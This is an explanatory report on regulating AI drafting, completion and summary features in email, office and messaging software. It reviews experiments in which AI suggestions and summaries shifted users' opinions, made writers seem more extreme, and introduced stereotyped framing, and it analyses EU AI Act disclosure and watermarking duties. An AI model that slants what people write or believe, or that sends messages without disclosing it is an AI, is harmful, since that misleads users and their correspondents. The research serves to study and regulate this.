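# Regulating AI suggestions and summaries built into email, office and messaging software

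## What built-in AI features are and whom they affect

A built-in AI feature is a generative function, meaning one that produces new text, which a software company has placed inside a program people already use for something else. It appears without their seeking it out. Email, office and messaging programs now contain a good many of these. They finish sentences, propose replies, redraft paragraphs and condense long conversations. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, which announced free drafting and reply tools in January 2026, put the number of Gmail users at 3 billion. On 10 November, as Google (2026) announced, a drafting tool and a tool that summarises email threads began to reach every adult with a work or school account on Workspace, the company's office suite. Both are default-on: they are active unless the user finds the setting and turns them off. (They do depend on a broader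 Gmail setting, "smart features", being on as well.)

Legislators wrote most of the laws that govern built-in AI features for other purposes. Consumer, privacy, competition, election and product liability law can all apply, as can the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence. Which laws apply depends on what the feature does and whom it affects.

### The main kinds

Spelling and grammar correction is the oldest and least controversial kind of built-in AI feature. In iOS 27, the iPhone system released in September 2026, automatic proofreading works wherever the user types, according to Apple (2026). But proofreading covers more than it used to. Gmail's Proofread tool offers suggestions "beyond spelling and grammar for conciseness, tone, and style", according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. Softening a message's tone changes the message in a way that fixing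 a misspelt name does not, so anyone who wants to exempt "spell-checkers" from a rule will have to separate the exempt functions from the regulated ones within a single product.

Text completion suggests how to continue what the user is typing, with anything from one word to several sentences. Gmail's version, Smart Compose, dates from 2018 and shows the suggested words in grey after the cursor. The user presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing to ignore them.

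A suggested reply is a ready-made answer to a received message, which the user can send or edit. Google launched Smart Reply in 2015 in Inbox, an email app it has since closed, and brought it to Gmail in 2017. It offered three short phrases, such as "Sounds good". Its 2026 replacement, Suggested Replies, draws on the whole conversation and copies the user's style. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail drafts the answer in the user's tone. WhatsApp's Writing Help tool, introduced in *Get the tone of your message right with private Writing Help* (2025), at first only reworked drafts that the user had begun. Since March 2026 it can also draft a response from the conversation, according to WhatsApp's *New Feature Roundup* (2026).

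Drafting and rewriting tools produce a whole message from an instruction or rework an existing one. In July Microsoft (2026) notified administrators that Copilot, its AI assistant, would appear inside the window where Outlook users compose email, and would be on by default for everyone with a Copilot licence. Microsoft revised the timetable in August. Apple's equivalent, Write with Siri, appears above the keyboard. It belongs to a package that Apple did not at first offer on iPhones in the EU, so officials in Brussels and Washington may have different AI features on their phones.

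Summaries give readers a shortened version of what somebody else wrote. Gmail puts one at the top of long threads. Apple's software summarizes long or stacked notifications, and WhatsApp summarizes unread messages. A summary doesn't write anything on the user's behalf, but a wrong one changes what the user believes another person wrote.

An assistant in the search bar answers questions, whereas the program used to return a list of messages. Google gives the example of asking Gmail which plumber quoted for a bathroom renovation last year. WhatsApp's search bar leads to Meta AI, a general chatbot. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) began investigating this arrangement as a possible abuse of dominance.

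Agents carry out multi-step tasks and can send messages themselves. Microsoft's Cowork, which became generally available in June 2026, can draft, answer, forward and send email through Outlook. Microsoft's *Application card* describes a step called action approval, in which Cowork pauses before a sensitive action such as sending an email. Cowork is therefore designed to have a person approve the message, though approving a finished email can take much less thought than writing one.

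Agents are also the least built-in of these products, because somebody usually has to buy them and tell them what to do. Collab365's *Microsoft releases Copilot Cowork for general use* reported that Cowork required a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence at launch, plus charges by use. Autopilot, which Microsoft announced in November, needs early access, an extra licence or both, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

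### How a suggestion reaches the screen

When the user opens a message, pauses in typing or presses a button, the program collects the draft so far, the thread above it, and sometimes much older material. A Google executive told Fortune (2026) that Gmail analyses past emails for the user's style, greetings and sign-offs, and for "what's going on in your life". A language model, which is a program trained to predict what text is likely to come next, then produces one or more candidates. Filters remove some of them, such as those that are offensive or nearly identical to others. (In 2018 Google stopped Smart Compose from proposing gendered pronouns after the model had suggested "him" for an investor.) The interface shows the remaining candidates as grey text, a row of buttons or a finished draft. The user sees only this last step of a process that the company controls throughout.

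### How they differ from a chatbot someone chooses

Text completions and suggested replies appear on the screen before a person has decided whether they want any, whereas someone who opens a chatbot such as ChatGPT has chosen to consult a machine and can weigh its answer accordingly. Unrequested suggestions can matter even if the person ignores them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes an experiment, led by Cornell University researchers, in which people filling in a survey on political issues were shown completions deliberately biased to one side. Participants' reported attitudes moved towards the AI's position, including among those who used none of its text. The experiment is evidence that such a feature can shift reported attitudes, but because the setting was an online survey and the bias was deliberate, it doesn't show what effect Gmail's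 suggestions have.

The output also becomes the user's own words. A suggested reply goes out under the user's name after one or two taps, whereas a chatbot's answer is presented as the chatbot's and the user must choose to copy it into an email. The companies are working to make suggested replies sound as if the user wrote them. According to Apple's release notes, reprinted in full in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, Siri adapts the user's style to each relationship, reusing phrases and punctuation from earlier conversations with that person.

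Fortune reported that, according to Google's internal figures, 70% of business users of Help me write in Gmail or Google Docs accepted its suggestion. These users had asked for a draft, so the figure does not show how often people accept text they did not ask for.

A reply or summary tool inside an email program also needs access to messages other people wrote, because it works from the thread, whereas a chatbot in a separate window works from what its user pastes in. Companies limit the exposure of these messages in different ways. Apple processes some requests on the device and others on servers whose contents, it promises, neither Apple nor anyone else can see. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the sealed cloud environment that WhatsApp uses. These designs restrict who can read the messages, but software still processes them to produce the suggestion.

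Finally, the company decides whether a feature is on by default. Google has turned on summaries and drafting for Workspace users, and Microsoft has done the same with Copilot in Outlook for licence holders. WhatsApp's summaries and Writing Help are off until the user turns them on, and Apple's features reach only "users who enable Apple Intelligence". All four companies offer roughly the same kind of help, so the technology doesn't require either setting. Changing the default later can also be contentious. National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025) reports that a Gmail user has sued Google in California, alleging that it silently switched from opt-in to default-on.

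Not every feature differs from a chatbot in all of these ways. Gmail's Help me write waits for an instruction, so it is much like a chatbot. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) reports that WhatsApp was adding separate Meta AI conversations to its chat list in November. These are a chatbot in a messaging app. Unrequested completions and replies are the least like a chatbot. A rule that treats everything labelled AI the same way will fit some of these products badly.

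### Four groups with different interests

The user is the person who types or reads. Users want to save time and be understood, and they look foolish when they send a wrong suggestion. Companies design for users and advertise to them.

The person who pays may not be the user, but a business or a parent with a family subscription. Sometimes nobody pays, as when Google made Help me write free for personal accounts. Payers care about the price and whether they can still buy the product without the feature. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in 2025 over what the company had told Microsoft 365 subscribers about both.

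Employees use whatever software their employer supplies. Workspace administrators can disable the Gmail features for everyone, and if they don't, individual users can still switch them off. Microsoft told administrators in its notice about Outlook that they had nothing to change, so the feature can reach staff even if the firm decided only to buy the licence. Employees may worry about effects their employer welcomes, such as an expectation of faster replies. Students are in much the same position, and Google's November expansion covers school accounts for users aged 18 and over.

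The correspondent is the other person in the exchange, such as the aunt with the cake, and has no contract with the user's software company about the feature. Gmail processes the aunt's message to draft a reply, and she may never learn that software wrote it. TechRound, a trade site, noted unease online about people using AI for messages that are meant to be heartfelt, but gave no figures.

A feature that benefits the user can disadvantage the people they correspond with. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) tells users that nobody else in a chat can see that they summarised it. This protects the user's privacy, as WhatsApp says, but the people whose messages were summarised can hardly object to something they cannot see. WhatsApp does give them one control, Advanced Chat Privacy, which keeps a chat's messages out of certain AI features. By default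 anyone in the chat can turn it on, as EFF, the American digital-rights group, points out, but anyone else can turn it off again.

Almost everybody belongs to more than one of these groups during a day, but a person's legal position tends to depend on their role at the time.

### Consumer law in outline

The main EU statute on how businesses treat consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its national law. The Directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. This includes the owner of a personal email account but generally excludes a company that buys Microsoft 365 and the employees who use it at work, although some member states extend parts of the protection to businesses. It is less clear how the Directive applies to people who write to the account's owner.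 An aunt who emails a relative's Gmail account may well be a consumer, but the Directive protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and she makes none about her relative's Gmail. The American counterpart is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 does not define a consumer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it to protect small businesses as well.

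A misleading practice is a false statement or an omission likely to change a consumer's decision. Under the Directive, a factually correct statement can still mislead if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. Leaving out, hiding or giving too late the information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision also counts. US law calls this deception. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or choose.

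An unfair practice is conduct that consumer law forbids because of its effect on choice or the injury it causes, even if nobody has said anything false. The Directive treats misleading practices as one kind of unfair practice, while American law keeps the two apart, which is clearer. Under the Directive's general test, conduct is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and good faith expected of a trader, and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. The Directive also bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence, and lists some practices that are always unlawful. Under the American test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The two tests could differ widely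 for a feature that costs nothing extra, since a default may distort a choice without causing measurable injury.

European courts judge most of these practices by the standard of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. If a practice targets a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group, and the Directive has a further rule for people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. The standard is a legal judgement, so a court can apply it without a survey, and the court need not assume that the consumer is perfectly rational. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair a consumer's decisions. That ruling leaves some room for arguments about defaults, which work largely because people don't change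 them. The FTC applies a similar "reasonable consumer" standard and also considers the targeted group where there is one.

National authorities enforce the Directive and act together on cross-border infringements through a network that the European Commission helps coordinate. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions, and individual consumers also have remedies. In the United States, the FTC enforces section 5. Individuals cannot sue under it, but state attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which allow private suits. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Australia's regulator must persuade a court to impose such a penalty.

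## Measuring how suggestions and summaries influence people

The experiment with biased completions described above was one of two that Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues published in Science Advances in March 2026, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The two experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and the researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before they collected the data. The results are among the most direct evidence that text completion can change what people think as well as what they write. How far the results apply to a product like Gmail depends on what the participants saw.

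### Completions with a deliberate slant

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw completions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Each completion was about 24 words long (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). A third group saw no completions but read a list of the AI's pro-testing arguments before starting. Afterwards everyone took a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones.

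Answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). People who had seen the biased completions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The list of arguments moved people less, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the whole effect. (The list also differed in timing, though. Its readers saw everything once, before writing, while the completions kept arriving as the essay took shape.)

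About 30% of the people given the biased tool accepted none of the AI's text, yet their answers still shifted. They were not randomly assigned to ignore the tool, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways. But people who ignore suggestions probably disagree with them more often than average, which would make a shift towards the AI's view harder to find.

The 1,097 participants in the second experiment had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure how far each person's views shifted. Each participant wrote about one of four topics, and the AI suggestions this time came from GPT-4. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the suggestions were slanted liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights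 for felons. Participants who received them shifted towards the positions the suggestions favoured, while the control group's views did not change. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

These experiments extend an earlier one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, a third with AI suggestions arguing that it is, and a third with AI suggestions arguing that it isn't. People given suggestions were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue the suggested side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those given favourable suggestions said social media was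 good for society, against 35% of those who wrote unaided. The two sets of suggestions shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), which is a small effect by the usual conventions. If answers in the 2026 experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.2, half a point would be roughly twice as large an effect.

Haste explains part of the effect on the writing, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still tended to favor the model's position.

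It isn't clear why AI suggestions shift people's opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or simply find the AI's arguments easier to recall. Jakesch and colleagues found that the slant appeared from participants' first sentence and did not build up, which counts against gradual persuasion by good arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes suggestions that arrive while writers are still forming their ideas and anchor their thinking, though the study was not designed to prove causation. The explanation matters for regulation because each cause would need a different remedy. For example, if the timing of suggestions causes the harm, a tool that waits until the user has written a draft should do less harm.

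The researchers built bias into the tool in all three experiments. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences suggested in the 2023 experiment supported the intended side, and a commercial email program is unlikely to be nearly as one-sided. But participants used the tool only once, whereas people use Gmail every day. The 2023 sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and someone paid to write about fracking may hold their view less firmly than someone writing to a colleague about something that matters to them. The researchers also surveyed participants soon after they wrote. Dolan notes that it remains unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary.

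### What ordinary models do without instructions to persuade

The best evidence on models that nobody has deliberately slanted concerns how writers come across, rather than what they believe. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%.

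Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6), and less angry (3.7). Readers also took them to be better educated and richer. The effects were in the same direction for all three models. The average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 4.8 to 6.0 when it had the writer's full paragraph. Tools that rework a draft therefore seem to distort less than tools that write from scratch.

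Writers welcomed some of this, such as seeming clearer, but most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, and the two effects go together. Röttger and colleagues told the model to preserve the writer's stance, but this made no significant difference. The extra extremity fell by 55% when they generated several versions and chose the one predicted to distort least, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. A company that fixed the problem this way would have a less popular product, so it has little commercial reason to try.

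The same researchers measured trust with a game. Each of 802 readers decided how much of 20p to give a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs changed opinions slightly more than human ones, by 1.4 points out of 100. Both differences were much larger where the AI had distorted most. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to the distortion, but AI also distorts most when the original is weak, so part of the pattern may arise because readers trust a poor paragraph less than a polished one.

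These readers did not know the writers. Friends and relatives have other evidence about a writer, so the effect on them could be smaller, or different if they suspect that software wrote the message. The models also ran outside any email program, and the instructions Google or Microsoft gives a model could change the result.

Even correcting grammar can alter meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. By a computer measure of meaning, the models changed the essays more than the students did when revising their own work, even when the researchers asked only for grammatical corrections. In one example, the student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks. The grammar edit said that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits,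 and deleted the student's "perhaps". An exemption for spell-checkers would need to exclude edits like this one.

In the same paper, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a model. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of the model. That figure is less convincing because participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may be the most likely to let a model write their essay.

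Suggestions can also make people write more like members of another culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, randomly assigned 60 Indian and 58 American participants to write with or without GPT-4o completions that looked much like Gmail's. Participants described a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote to their boss to ask for two weeks' leave. With the completions, Indians wrote more like Americans and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The completions also sped up their writing less than the Americans'. The groups were small (only 24 Indians wrote without AI), but this is one of the few experiments to combine the kind of interface people already use with a model that had not been told to take a side.

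### Why a warning may not help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the AI was biased before they wrote, and told others right after. Neither warning reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. The warnings were also much blunter than anything a company is likely to put in its own product. Science News reports that the team also tested a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's line about making mistakes, and that it didn't work either.

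Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings changed what another 669 writers did with the AI's text. One pop-up, for example, told some writers that AI tends to make their political opinion seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

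Two quite different experiments give little support to a rule that relies on a notice to protect the writer. A notice could still help writers decide to switch a feature off, or benefit the people they write to, but neither experiment tested these effects.

Williams-Ceci, talking to Dolan, wondered whether a warning has to appear beside the biased suggestion itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a prototype close to this, an editor that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is becoming to the AI's suggestion. In a study where participants thought aloud, they used the display to decide when to paraphrase and how much they wanted the AI to shape their text. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether opinions shifted less, and paraphrasing an argument can lower the similarity score while leaving the AI's argument in place. The paper also found that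 a complete answer pulled people's writing towards the AI's more than an outline did, so offering less text may work better than adding warnings.

### Summaries

A summary influences the person who reads it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages included a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only benefits or only harms. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results, and the summary drew only on those, so it changed the emphasis without adding information.

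Reading a summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale in the direction it leaned, compared with seeing no summary. Summaries about harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. The slant was again deliberate, and participants could not click through to the results, whereas someone reading an email summary can open the email.

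AI summaries can also slant a text even when nobody asks for it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared media interviews and Amazon reviews with AI summaries of them. Most of the models changed the framing, for example by making a favourable review sound less so, in 14.5% to 16% of cases. A small Microsoft model did so in 34.5%. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) often found more framing (selective emphasis and omission) in news summaries from 27 models than in summaries written by people. Some of these models are now old and none of the texts were private messages, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current email program does.

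In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested Apple's summaries by running invented texts through the model behind Apple Intelligence. In 200 news stories, the summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white people, 64% for black people and over 80% for Hispanic or Asian people. The organisation also wrote 70,000 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The model picked one of them in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, so about half of all these summaries replaced an ambiguous pronoun with a stereotyped reading. In another 900 ambiguous social situations, Apple's model invented an association 15% of the time. A Google model a third of the size did so 6% of the time, which suggests that the problem is at least partly avoidable.

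This is evidence about a product on sale, or very nearly. AI Forensics reached the model through the interface that Apple gives to developers, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains, so it did not examine summaries of users' real messages. It published in February 2026, before iOS 27. It also measured what the model wrote and not what readers came to believe. (Plainly false notifications, which Apple's software has also produced, raise questions of liability more than of influence.)

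*Study Finds Apple’s AI Email Summaries Can Alter Message Emphasis* (2025), a press release from the consultancy North Coast Communications, covers actual email. It reports that Apple's summaries can alter an email's meaning and emphasis, and describes this as a risk for public agencies and companies that rely on precise mass emails. A communications consultancy has an interest in that conclusion, so a regulator should test the claim independently before basing a rule on it.

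### How to run an influence test

None of these experiments measures how completions in Gmail or Outlook affect users' opinions, but a regulator or company could measure this with much the same design.

The first step is to determine which way the product leans on each topic by collecting its completions and having independent raters judge them. Otherwise, a liberal slant on one topic and a conservative slant on another could cancel out and look like no influence. The audit with paired drafts, described later, determines the product's lean more thoroughly.

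The tester then randomly assigns people to write without AI, with the product as sold, or with a neutral AI. Comparing the opinions of the product group with those of the no-AI group gives the product's total effect. Comparing the product group with the neutral-AI group shows how much of that effect comes from the product's slant rather than from having any suggestions on the screen. A neutral AI is hard to build, because the ordinary models that Röttger and colleagues used all made writers seem more extreme, and telling one of them to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. The tester should therefore offer the neutral group equal numbers of completions for each side and have raters confirm the balance.

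Participants state their opinions some weeks before writing, immediately afterwards, and again about four weeks later. Only the last survey can show whether a shift lasts. Researchers should mix the opinion questions with unrelated ones, as in the Cornell experiments. They should also analyze all participants in the groups they were assigned to, including those who ignored every suggestion, because dropping those people would undo the random assignment.

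The number of people needed in each arm, n, is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which is the risk of reporting a shift when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ if it exists. For a shift of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, this gives 2 × 2.8² × 1.2² / 0.2², or about 565 people per arm and 1,695 for all three. Xu and colleagues offer a check on the formula. They calculated that they needed 400 people per condition to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and the formula gives 392.

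The required sample size depends far more on δ, the shift to be detected, than on anything else in the calculation. Detecting a half-point shift, like the one in the Cornell experiments, takes 91 people per arm, while detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 2,260. If nobody has deliberately biased a product, any effect it has will probably be small, and a test no bigger than the published experiments could easily miss it. Even a small shift might matter across Gmail's 3 billion users.

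If a quarter of participants don't answer the delayed survey, the tester has to start with about 754 per arm to finish with 565. Adjusting for the opinions collected beforehand reduces the number needed, because those opinions account for much of the difference between people. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, only about half as many participants have to finish, or about 290 per arm.

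The second Cornell experiment, in which warnings failed, had four groups: unaided, unwarned, warned and told afterwards. If these were equal in size, each had about 274 people. By the same arithmetic, the experiment might not have detected a warning that removed a third of the shift, even with the help of the earlier survey. Its result is therefore good evidence that warnings don't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that they do nothing.

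A company that finds no shift also can't rule out a small one. With 565 people per arm and no adjustment for earlier opinions, the margin of error is about 0.14 points either way, so even an estimate of exactly zero is compatible with a real shift of that size. To rule out a shift larger than 0.1 points, the company would need at least 1,100 people in each arm.

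## Deciding whether a feature must be disclosed or its text marked

Legislators have mostly chosen to require disclosure, although warnings did little to protect writers in the experiments described above. Three duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act could apply to email, office and messaging software. Article 50(1) requires the provider, the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, to make sure people know when they are interacting with it. Article 50(2) requires the provider to give the system's output a machine-readable marking that software can detect. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, an organisation that uses the system professionally, to visibly label some published text.

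Google is the provider of Gmail's AI features. A firm whose staff use them is a deployer, but the individual employees are not. Someone writing to relatives isn't a deployer either, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The first two duties therefore fall on the software company, regardless of who uses the feature.

The Act is brief on these questions, so most of the detail comes from guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 as C(2026) 5054. Under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they became applicable only on formal adoption, which followed on 5 November. The adopted text is C(2026) 7702, published in the Official Journal as C/2026/6005. Lawyers relying on the July text should check it against the November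 version. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) has four elements. There must be an AI system, which rules out traditional out-of-office messages and quick answers that follow fixed rules. The provider must intend the system to interact, meaning that information or actions pass both ways "with a genuine conversational or responsive character". One prompt and one reply are enough, and either side can start. The interaction must be direct, so it doesn't count if another person passes on what the AI wrote. The interaction must also be with natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies or other software.

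The European Commission lists text auto-completion among the systems outside Article 50(1), along with spam filters and tools for translation and transcription. It gives no separate reason for auto-completion, but the same line of the list refers to systems where the user "only sees the AI output" and cannot interact with them, which may be the explanation. Someone applying the four elements without the list could reach the opposite result. A court might well call auto-completion responsive, because the software suggests words that fit what the user has typed, then responds again after the user accepts them or types something else.

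The list also doesn't define auto-completion or limit its length. A suggested reply doesn't complete anything, since the user has not begun to write. It is probably outside Article 50(1) as well, because the user can only accept or ignore it. If the program lets the user ask for a friendlier or shorter version, the exchange starts to look like a conversation.

Gmail's Help me write is a clearer case. The user gives one prompt and receives one draft in reply. An assistant that answers questions in the search bar is also covered, since the list excludes search only when it retrieves information without generating or modifying content.

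No notice is needed where an average person, judged by much the same standard as consumer law's average consumer, would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It accepts the exception for an internal assistant used by staff who have had proper training and know that they are using AI, but not for a system open to the general public whose users include people, such as children or the elderly, for whom the interaction is less obvious. The same drafting tool could therefore need a notice in a personal account but not in a firm that has trained its staff.

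Giving notice is easy, because a single prominent statement before the first interaction is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". A brand name like Copilot or Gemini is probably too vague as well, unless "AI" appears beside it.

### The person who receives the message

A correspondent who receives an AI-drafted reply is not interacting directly with an AI system when a person sends it, as when an aunt asks about bringing cake and her relative taps to send Gmail's draft answer. The European Commission gives the similar example of customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate. But it says the mere possibility that a human could step in doesn't remove the duty to disclose. In services that blend AI and human answers, AI output is exempt from disclosure only if humans have "properly reviewed and sent"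 it as the main people in the conversation.

The Commission doesn't say how much reading a proper review takes. A glance is enough for a suggested reply like "Sounds good" but surely not for a four-paragraph draft, and the provider can't reliably tell how carefully the user read it. Most writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left the AI's version unedited, though some may have read it closely and been satisfied. Since the duty in Article 50(1) concerns how the provider designs the system, an exemption that depends on how carefully each user reads will be hard to enforce.

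If an AI agent answers an email by itself, it must tell the recipient that it is an AI. The European Commission lists "managing correspondence" among the tasks that bring an agent within Article 50(1) of the AI Act. The provider must design the agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. One acceptable method is an AI label at the top of the email. Because the provider can't foresee every interaction, the agent must identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. It must also identify itself to its user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

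The text of Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with AI. The Commission added the duty to name the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and a company could therefore contest that duty in court. The addition is still sensible, because an aunt who knows only that an AI has declined her cake can't tell whether the refusal came from her relative.

Microsoft's Cowork falls between the two cases because it writes the email but waits for approval before sending it. If the user opens and reads each message, Microsoft can argue that the user is the one corresponding. That argument is much weaker if the user approves twenty messages with one click. A company that wants to avoid the question can label everything its agent sends.

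### Marking the text

Article 50(2) applies to any AI system that generates or manipulates text, images, audio or video, whether or not the system is conversational, so the exclusion of auto-completion from Article 50(1) doesn't apply here. Text that mixes human and AI writing is also covered. The provider must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and must make available a means of detecting the mark.

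The exception most relevant to office software is for AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing". The European Commission explains this as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. Grammar correction, spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing and translation are exempt. A second exception, for systems that don't substantially alter the deployer's input, has much the same effect. Editing is no longer exempt once it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Summaries must carry a mark, and so must paraphrases and rewrites that go beyond minor correction.

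Tone tools are harder to classify. Under the general test, a change of style is enough to lose the exception, even if the meaning stays the same. But the Commission's example of what the provider must mark is rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that all three have to change. A tool that makes a curt email polite without altering its request would lose the exception under the general test, but perhaps not under the example. The general test seems the better guide, since the other passage is only an example, but a company could argue otherwise in good faith.

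The exception also depends on what the tool did to the particular text. Under the guidelines, Google may leave minor corrections by Gmail's Proofread unmarked, but must mark substantial ones. The software would have to tell the two apart as it runs, which is difficult because a tool's name doesn't show how much it will change. Abdulhai and colleagues found a "grammar" edit that reversed the view a student had expressed on self-driving cars, which would not qualify as standard editing on any reading.

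The European Commission excludes very short outputs from Article 50(2), which it describes as "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters". Its examples include single words, image captions and button labels. A one-word completion is therefore excluded, but a two-sentence completion does not obviously resemble any of these examples.

A voluntary code of practice sets a more definite threshold. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's account of the final code, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words in English) and need not watermark anything shorter. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations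 had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories of the part for providers.

Most completions, suggested replies and notification summaries are well below that length. The completions in the first Cornell experiment were too, yet they shifted people's opinions. The Commission's exclusion of single words doesn't clearly cover such texts, but the code doesn't call for a watermark on them. A company that has signed the code can reasonably rely on it. A company that hasn't must show that its own measures are adequate, and would presumably argue that Article 50(2) requires marking only as far as technically feasible.

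The threshold also seems to apply to each output separately. Someone could accept ten 30-word completions and send a 300-word email written almost entirely by AI without any single suggestion reaching the limit.

### Why short text is hard to mark

An image file has room for a hidden signal. Plain text has only its words, so a watermark has to lie in which words the model chooses. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model leans towards one half. Nobody reading the text would notice. A detector with the key counts how many tokens come from the favoured half and compares the count with the 50% that chance would produce. If the share is g and the text has T tokens, the result is

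$$z = 2\,(g - 0.5)\,\sqrt{T}$$

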